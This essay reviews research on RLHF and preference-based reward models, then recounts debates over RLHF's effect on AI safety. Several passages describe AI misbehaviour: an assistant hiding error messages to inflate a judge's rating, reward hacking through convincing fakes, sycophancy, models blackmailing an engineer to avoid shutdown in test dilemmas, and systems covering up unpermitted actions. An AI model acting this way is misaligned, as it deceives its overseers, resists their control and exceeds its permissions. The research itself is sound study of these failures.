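A test exposes the wrong answer only if it uses evidence other than people's first impressions. A RewardBench pair with a verified label would expose it, because a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher gets no credit. A program that compares the answer with a known solution would also work. For the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, a trial could check whether the object leaves the table. A live test might expose the mistake if users discover it later and the company measures what they do next. A constraint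 would help only if an engineer had written one against that particular error.

### Pairwise contests between robots

In 2025, RoboArena brought blind pairwise comparisons to robotics. Its purpose was to compare general-purpose robot policies, which are supposed to work in many places, without building one standard laboratory scene that would soon become familiar. Evaluators at seven institutions, all using the same type of robot arm, chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each comparison, an evaluator ran two policies without knowing which was which, then said which had done better. The first study collected more than 600 of these comparisons among seven policies.

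Comparing two robots takes longer than comparing two chatbot answers because an evaluator has to put the objects back between runs. RoboArena therefore uses trained evaluators instead of casual visitors. They also score how much of the task each robot completed, since two robots may both fail but one may come much closer to succeeding. Its statistical model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to account for differences in task difficulty. RoboArena reports that this approach ranked the policies more accurately than the usual tests at a single site.

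Someone watching a real robot arm miss a cup is harder to fool than someone reading a confident answer about an unfamiliar subject. But 600 pairwise comparisons give each of seven policies only about 170 runs, and a policy that injures someone once in a thousand runs would probably complete them all without injuring anyone.

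## Do the shared assumptions about people hold?

None of the six assumptions is literally true. Some of the errors hardly affect a trained system, but others can ruin it. Lambert and colleagues trace the problem to the move from control to language, where values are much vaguer. They distinguish assumptions, which have a body of theory behind them, from "presumptions", which are only common practice. Philosophers and economists have argued for centuries over whether people's goals can be measured. Developers of RLHF mostly presumed that they could ignore changes in people's preferences and merge many people's judgements into one model.

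This argument is historical, so it can show where the assumptions might fail but not how far they do. Other researchers have tested the assumptions with experiments and proofs.

### Do people add up rewards?

People who compare two clips don't seem to add up the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

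Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which here means how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If every action has a predictable result, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. Suppose every step costs a van 1 point until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. If the van takes two steps towards the destination, its total is −2 and V(end) is −3, so its regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, its total is still −2, but V(end) is −7, so its regret is 4. Someone who judges clips of these two trips by total reward would choose each one half the time. If the Bradley-Terry model uses regret instead, it predicts that people will choose the clip of the van heading towards its destination 98 per cent of the time.

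Knox and colleagues tested which version fits real people by recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught the participants a game about driving a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid and let them play it. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each square of road cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 answers remained.

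Regret predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Neither model predicted people well, though: regret gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, and summed reward about 54 per cent. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there were plenty of comparisons, and regret did so more often when there were few. Knox and colleagues had even collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help summed reward. Without that batch, summed reward did worse than random driving.

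Summed reward also leaves some goals undetermined. Comparing equally long clips by summed reward can't distinguish losing 1 point per step from gaining 1 point per step, because adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals equally. But a van that loses a point per step should reach its destination as quickly as possible, while one that gains a point per step should stay on the road forever. Comparing clips by regret does distinguish these two goals.

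*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) offers the best defence of summed reward. It notes that a reward function is simpler to learn from sums than from regret, and that the main method for training language models can be derived from either. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly meet these conditions, so the objection to summed reward matters more for short clips of robots than for chatbots. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training can influence how people judge. The contractors in 2017, for example, were told to consider only what happened in the clip.

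### Does the pattern of errors matter?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about a group of raters. The model assumes that every answer has one true value, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer that then looks better. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair.

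They argue that developers can do without most of this. A program that picks the best of several answers only needs their correct order, which stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change. To test the idea, they trained ordinary classifiers to estimate, from one answer at a time, whether it won its comparison, then used the estimates as scores. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally chose better answers than Bradley-Terry reward models. The Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

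The labels came from existing reward models, with simulated errors that followed a logistic curve. The Bradley-Terry model therefore often lost the comparison even when its assumption about errors was correct. But the experiment didn't include raters who are reliable on short answers and guess on long ones. The theory behind it also assumes that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in quality is larger, so it doesn't cover mistakes that most raters share.

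When training includes a KL penalty, the size of the scores matters even if their order is correct. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty, so it changes how far the policy moves from its starting model.

Sun and colleagues also questioned comparing only answers to the same prompt. Two answers from one model are often so similar that they are hard to tell apart. Comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models in their simulations. A program can easily compare the scores of a recipe and some tax advice, but it is less clear that a person can judge which is the better answer.

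### When no single score fits

A group's preferences can be circular even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can capture such a group preference. Kaufmann and colleagues call this limitation a decisive disadvantage of the usual models, though they acknowledge that assuming a consistent ranking often simplifies the mathematics.

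In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose dropping the score. They train a model to compare two answers and predict which one people will prefer. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For the three people above, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose to one of the other answers two times out of three.

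They also show how sensitive a single score can be to small changes in the population. In their example, three types of people each have one firm preference and otherwise choose at random. The first type prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the first type makes up 32.3 per cent of the population, just under a third, and the other two are equally common, A gets the highest score. A policy that only maximises the score will then always choose A, although A loses to B in 66 per cent of comparisons. If the first type is slightly more common than the others, the policy always chooses B.

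But ordinary RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which makes this switch more gradual. In the example, A's fitted score is only 0.02 higher than B's. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the trained policy gives A 37 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 33 per cent. The Nash policy's split is similar, at 34, 34 and 32 per cent. With a strength of 0.001, as in Anthropic's early assistant, the trained policy would give A almost every time.

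Munos and colleagues tried Nash learning on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. Their best version beat ordinary RLHF in 60 per cent of comparisons, while several others did no better than RLHF. They present the test as showing that the method is practical, not that it is superior. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since applied Nash learning to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that spreading probability over several answers keeps a record of unresolved disagreement.

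Mixing answers isn't always sensible, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90 per cent sure the answer to a question is yes. It should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the rest of the time.

A single score also can't represent someone who finds two options incomparable. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer "can't tell", but discarded those pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats such answers as information. Someone comparing a fast drive with a safe one may decline to choose because neither is better in both respects. The paper's version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each option several scores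 and makes "incomparable" a likely answer when the scores strongly conflict. The paper proves that no suitable model with several objectives can keep the simple bowl-shaped loss of the Bradley-Terry model, so training may settle on a poor fit. The scores also lead to a set of possible trade-offs, and somebody still has to choose among them.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Limited information is more dangerous than an inexact formula, because training can reward a system for exploiting what the judge can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who sees part of each run, guesses the rest and tends to prefer whichever run seems better on average. A policy trained on these judgements learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

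Lang and colleagues prove that if such a policy is worse than the best possible one, it must make its results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation"), give up some real value to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or both. The proof assumes that any given situation always looks the same to the judge.

Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −5. A judge who sees no messages thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation worked, so values it at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. If the installation fails, hiding the error raises the judge's estimate from −5 to 4 without helping the user. If it succeeds, the assistant can prove this with a long log that wastes half a point of the user's time. The log raises the judge's estimate from 4 to 4.5 but lowers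 the real value from 5 to 4.5.

Designers who know what the judge sees and believes can account for this when they fit the rewards. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers all the information needed to find the best policy, and it improved performance in small experiments. In other cases, different goals predict the same answers, so designers can't tell which goal is right even with unlimited comparisons. Designers also seldom know exactly what a judge believes.

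Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which also require other methods, though they admit the boundary is soft. They count a judge's limited view as tractable, presumably because developers can often show the judge more. But people also miss errors they can see. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They consider this problem fundamental, along with the danger that systems will learn to mislead their judges, because a reward model learns what people approve of rather than what benefits them.

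### Preferences that change

Recommender researchers had shown in simulations that a system can gain by changing its users' tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should aim for when this is possible. Their framework gives the same person different reward functions at different times, so an action that is good by the person's current standards may be bad by their later ones. They compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

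Suppose someone would give an evening of reading 5 points and an evening of short videos 2, but would give videos 6 after a year of watching them. A system that goes by the later score will lead this person to watch videos instead of reading. A system that goes by today's score won't, but it also won't encourage someone who gives opera 2 points to keep trying it, even if that person would come to love it and give it 6. Both scores rise from 2 to 6, so designers need some other way to tell a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

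Over short periods, fixed preferences are still a reasonable approximation, because a person's taste in summaries hardly changes from one answer to the next.

### What pooling hides

Some problems with pooling come from who the raters are. Casper and colleagues report that about half of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. They consider choosing representative raters a tractable problem, but they consider fitting one reward function to people who want different things a fundamental one. That problem would remain even if the raters were perfectly representative.

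Suppose answer A is short, and answer B adds a warning about a drug. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A by 1 point. The other 40 per cent take the drug and prefer B by 5 points. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in A's favour.

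The result reverses if each rater makes errors in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The majority then choose A only 73 per cent of the time, because their preference is weak, while the minority choose B more than 99 per cent of the time. A wins only 44 per cent of all comparisons, and B's fitted score is 0.24 higher than A's. As Thurstone saw, the inconsistency in raters' choices indicates how large a difference is, so perfectly consistent choices don't reveal its size. But if the majority preferred A by 2 points, A's fitted score would be 0.12 higher even with these errors, although B would still be better by 0.8 points on average.

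Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the underlying problem in 2023. Lang and colleagues describe that work as an analysis of what RLHF does when the learning algorithm lacks relevant information, such as who the raters are. Casper and colleagues show that something similar can happen with a single judge. In their example, the judge always gives one kind of answer 1 point. The judge gives another kind 10 points 40 per cent of the time, but otherwise overlooks its merits and gives it 0. The second kind averages 4 points but loses most comparisons with the first.

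The claim that B is better on average also needs defending, because it treats one person's point as equal to another's. Lambert and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether anyone can combine people's preferences this way. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by modelling raters separately or by adapting a system to each user, as recommender systems do. But if everyone gets the same policy, somebody has to decide how much each group's preferences count.

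### When a false model is good enough

A false model of people can still be useful. Summed reward produced good drivers in the delivery game, and raters much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though its training pooled the judgements of about 40 contractors. Errors in such a model affect the choice of answer only if they change which answer ranks highest. Many don't, particularly when the errors are random and the options differ clearly in quality.

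This defence fails when a policy searches widely enough to find options that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a convincing fake that scores higher than any honest answer. A program that picks the highest-scoring of four answers will pick a fake 0.4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63 per cent of the time, and with 5,000, more than 99 per cent. Collecting more comparisons will correct the reward model only if the judges can recognise the fakes. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, designers should expect reward hacking by default. They also cite experiments in which it became more likely as systems became more capable.

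## Did the spread of the method help AI safety?

The spread of the method probably helped make today's chatbots safer. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it helped with the far more capable systems they were worried about in 2017. They also disagree about what companies would have built without OpenAI's safety team, which matters because the team deserves little credit or blame if others would soon have developed the method anyway.

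### What carried the method

People carried the method between communities and companies. Yisong Yue took dueling bandits from search engines to exoskeletons. A small group of colleagues connects many of the early teams that trained language models on human preferences, and Christiano gives part of this history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and started its language-model team the next year. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. Some of the team began applying the results to OpenAI's products, in a group that Ryan Lowe later led. Christiano left in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper at DeepMind, replaced him. Leike now works at Anthropic.

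Dario Amodei, once Christiano's manager, had left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said the group shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they would also need alignment, because computing power alone doesn't give a model values. In a conversation between Anthropic's founders, he connected the two, saying RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models weren't smart enough for it. That is probably an overstatement, as Christiano points out that Alec Radford started OpenAI's work on generative pre-training, the basis of the GPT models, for reasons unrelated to alignment. But Amodei's account suggests that safety researchers helped to spread large language models as well as RLHF.

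Code and data reached people who had never met any of these researchers. In 2017, OpenAI released a tool for collecting comparisons of clips. It later released the code for its 2019 language experiments and the comparisons of summaries from 2020. Anthropic released its comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. TRL, a free software library maintained by the company Hugging Face, at first largely followed OpenAI's 2019 method. A developer can use it to run RLHF or DPO without reading anything about AI safety.

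Surveys did less to spread the method, though they helped readers see that separate fields were working on the same problem. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote the 2018 survey of dueling bandits and the 2023 survey of RLHF by Kaufmann and colleagues, as well as one of the two 2011 papers that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. But language-model developers were already using the method by 2023.

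Commercial value best explains when companies adopted the method. Code had been available since 2017, but most did so only after InstructGPT and ChatGPT had shown that customers liked the results.

### Changing the method while adopting it

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how farmers and others take up new practices, used the word "re-invention" for the changes people make to an innovation as they adopt it. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, he argued that such changes are common when a tool suits many different problems, and that innovations people can adapt tend to spread faster and last longer.

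Most adopters of preference-based reward learning kept the comparisons and a loss based on the difference between two scores, but changed who or what did the judging. Anthropic used an AI judge for harmlessness, and Kuaishou used predictions of how long people would watch. Control engineers kept their limits outside the learned score.

Rogers used "re-invention" to mean the changes people make to an innovation as they adopt it. The term doesn't cover independent invention, so it doesn't explain why recommender researchers and Christiano's team used nearly the same loss. It also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. For example, training on a fixed set of comparisons is convenient but loses the protection of continuing feedback.

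In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators worked together using the same specimens and maps, even though each group had its own reasons for caring about the museum. Star and Griesemer called the specimens and maps boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough to serve each group's purposes but stable enough for every group to recognise.

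Researchers used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on them, Williams and colleagues used some of them as safety data, and *Rufus-Air* kept only the prompts. The comparisons look like a boundary object only in the loose sense that Star later complained about, in which the term covers anything with several interpretations. She had meant things that let groups work together without agreeing, and these researchers didn't work together.

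Safety researchers at OpenAI saw RLHF as practice for supervising stronger systems, while the company saw it as a way to please customers. InstructGPT served both purposes, so nobody had to decide which mattered more. The two purposes conflicted in 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Did the basic method have to come first?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in 2023 about two months after ChatGPT launched, Christiano answered critics who thought RLHF had made AI more dangerous by making it more profitable. His main opponent in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

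Christiano's case starts from the reasoning behind the 2017 work, which was that researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Debate and recursive reward modelling need much of the same machinery as RLHF. Building a system also shows which worries are real, and this matters to Christiano because he thinks the safety community takes some weak arguments too seriously.

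Much of what followed supports this claim. Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation and Williams and colleagues' on manipulation both needed working versions of preference-based training. Some critics say RLHF only hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or train them with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He also doubts that developers without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, since they had plenty of cruder fixes to try first.

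Christiano himself makes the best argument that the early work achieved little. He had expected debate, and methods that break questions into parts, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He now thinks the models needed to be roughly 100 times larger. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on ideas that worked with small models.

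### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano is sure that someone would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. His example is John Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano believes Schulman's team built ChatGPT.

Habryka answers that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He points out that no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities set up its own RLHF process between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. (He gives the gap as a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.) He would be more convinced by RLHF teams that had no connection to Christiano's.

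The longer history supports Christiano's view that someone would have applied the method to language models anyway, but it doesn't show when. The Bradley-Terry model and preference-based reinforcement learning each had more than one independent inventor, so this further step would very probably have happened too. Meta was using RLHF by 2023, but ChatGPT had already shown how popular a chatbot trained this way could be, so Meta's decision is poor evidence of what it would have done without that example.

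If RLHF was inevitable, its developers also deserve less credit for it. If other people would have built it two years later, OpenAI's safety team brought forward both the commercial benefits and the safety research by two years. One commenter concluded that the work must then have been neutral overall. Christiano disagreed, because doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial importance, and he thinks companies would have had it anyway by the time it became commercially important. If he is right, safety researchers gained several years of practice without speeding up commercial use much. But this defence depends on how much they learned in those years, so his mistake about debate is a serious one.

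### How much did ChatGPT owe to RLHF?

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano disagreed, because the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of use, and the public's surprise at language models' progress. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

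Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year found the step from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 much more noticeable. On the day ChatGPT came out, another commenter found it clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002.

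This test compares two ways of using people's ratings. It can't show what human feedback contributed, because both models had learned from such ratings. OpenAI may also have trained the models on different data.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". Other commenters thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that even text-davinci-002 did not. One suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones, and that companies care a lot about bad answers when deciding whether to release a product. If so, both men could be partly right, because two models could seem about equally good in ordinary use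 even if only one was fit to release to millions of people.

### Days, weeks or months

Both men tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result, and both called their figures guesses.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | Probably agrees with $10 billion, if "AI investment" is defined broadly | About $10 billion |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |
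| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much sooner because of Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | No estimate |

Christiano's estimate of "a few days" covers his own part in RLHF and early language models, while Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks covers the whole release of ChatGPT, so the two are not directly comparable. For ChatGPT alone, the midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's estimate, its share would be 4 to 8 weeks.

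Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano estimated that a lasting increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, and so count three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's figure by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which accounts for much of the difference between their estimates. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. When Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

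They also disagreed about how much a few weeks matter. Christiano thought waking the public up to AI a week earlier had done little harm, because people were doing so little work each week to reduce the risks in 2018. He also thought holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He compared holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. One commenter replied that a sudden realisation would be less of a problem if everyone then agreed not to rush ahead. Habryka worried more about Microsoft and Google joining the race, which he thought would make regulation harder.

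Companies wanted what RLHF offered, and they also found other ways to get it, such as DPO and AI judges. This supports Christiano's view that no single technique was essential, although both methods grew out of RLHF. Later events can't show whether the right figure was two weeks or twelve, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI's safety team had worked on something else.

The discussion may also have focused on the wrong technology. Christiano said the big argument for a negative impact was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models, not that they had worked on RLHF. If Amodei's account of why they scaled up the models is even partly right, RLHF may have sped up AI most before anyone used it in a product.

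### Safer, or just more capable?

Christiano did not think that improving RLHF automatically counted as progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to show that their work addressed important failures. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests a similar concern by comparing safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore "safetywash" by presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

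If a test of honesty consists of factual questions, a larger model will answer more of them correctly because it has learned more facts, even if its developers have done nothing to make it honest. To test whether they have made it more honest, you would need to compare models with equal factual knowledge, or give a model a reason to lie about facts it can otherwise state correctly.

*Safetywashing* proposes to define AI safety research by goals that experiments can separate from general capability. This definition is sensible for deciding where safety researchers are most needed, but it is hard to apply to RLHF, which made InstructGPT both more useful and, by OpenAI's definition, better aligned. A benchmark that correlates with capability can also measure something important. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer, even though the improvement didn't come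 from safety research.

A more direct test is to keep the same model and change only its training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, aiming to improve its safety scores while largely preserving its general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents.

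So training can make a model safer by these measures without making it more capable. But these problems suited the experiment because public benchmarks for them already existed. The researchers contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, which Christiano had in mind when he began working on RLHF.

### How far the training reaches

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in the Claude 4 models mostly to a gap in their training. Nearly all of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from conversations, which had been enough for a chatbot but included no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In the dilemmas,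 the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act as an AI in fiction might. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the bad behaviour apparently came from what the model had learned by predicting text, and that it appeared in situations that later training had not covered. This is nearly the opposite of the problem that some of Christiano's critics saw in 2023. They thought that a model trained only to predict text was safer than one trained with RLHF, because its behaviour stayed closer to patterns in the real world.

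They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this training | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

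Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than having another language model pick them, which had produced the 15 per cent result. The reward model had been useful for conversations, but they think that it, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations, where the AI could act.

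Doing well on the tests didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on scenarios much like the tests reduced blackmail but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations led to better results in those audits, although the conversations looked much less like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

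Other kinds of training also generalised. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding tool descriptions to harmlessness training also helped, even though the tools were of no use for the task. These results come from older models in artificial situations, so they show which kinds of training generalise better, but not how often current models misbehave in real use.

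The documents a model is trained on before alignment training can also change what it learns from that training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents. Good answers in training are compatible with many values, just as behaviour is compatible with many rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

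Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that better generalisation is possible, but evidently developers can't yet rely on it.

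Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This worsens an old weakness of preference-based training, because a judge who reads only the answer and the written reasoning will miss more of how the model reached the answer. His team now prioritizes methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
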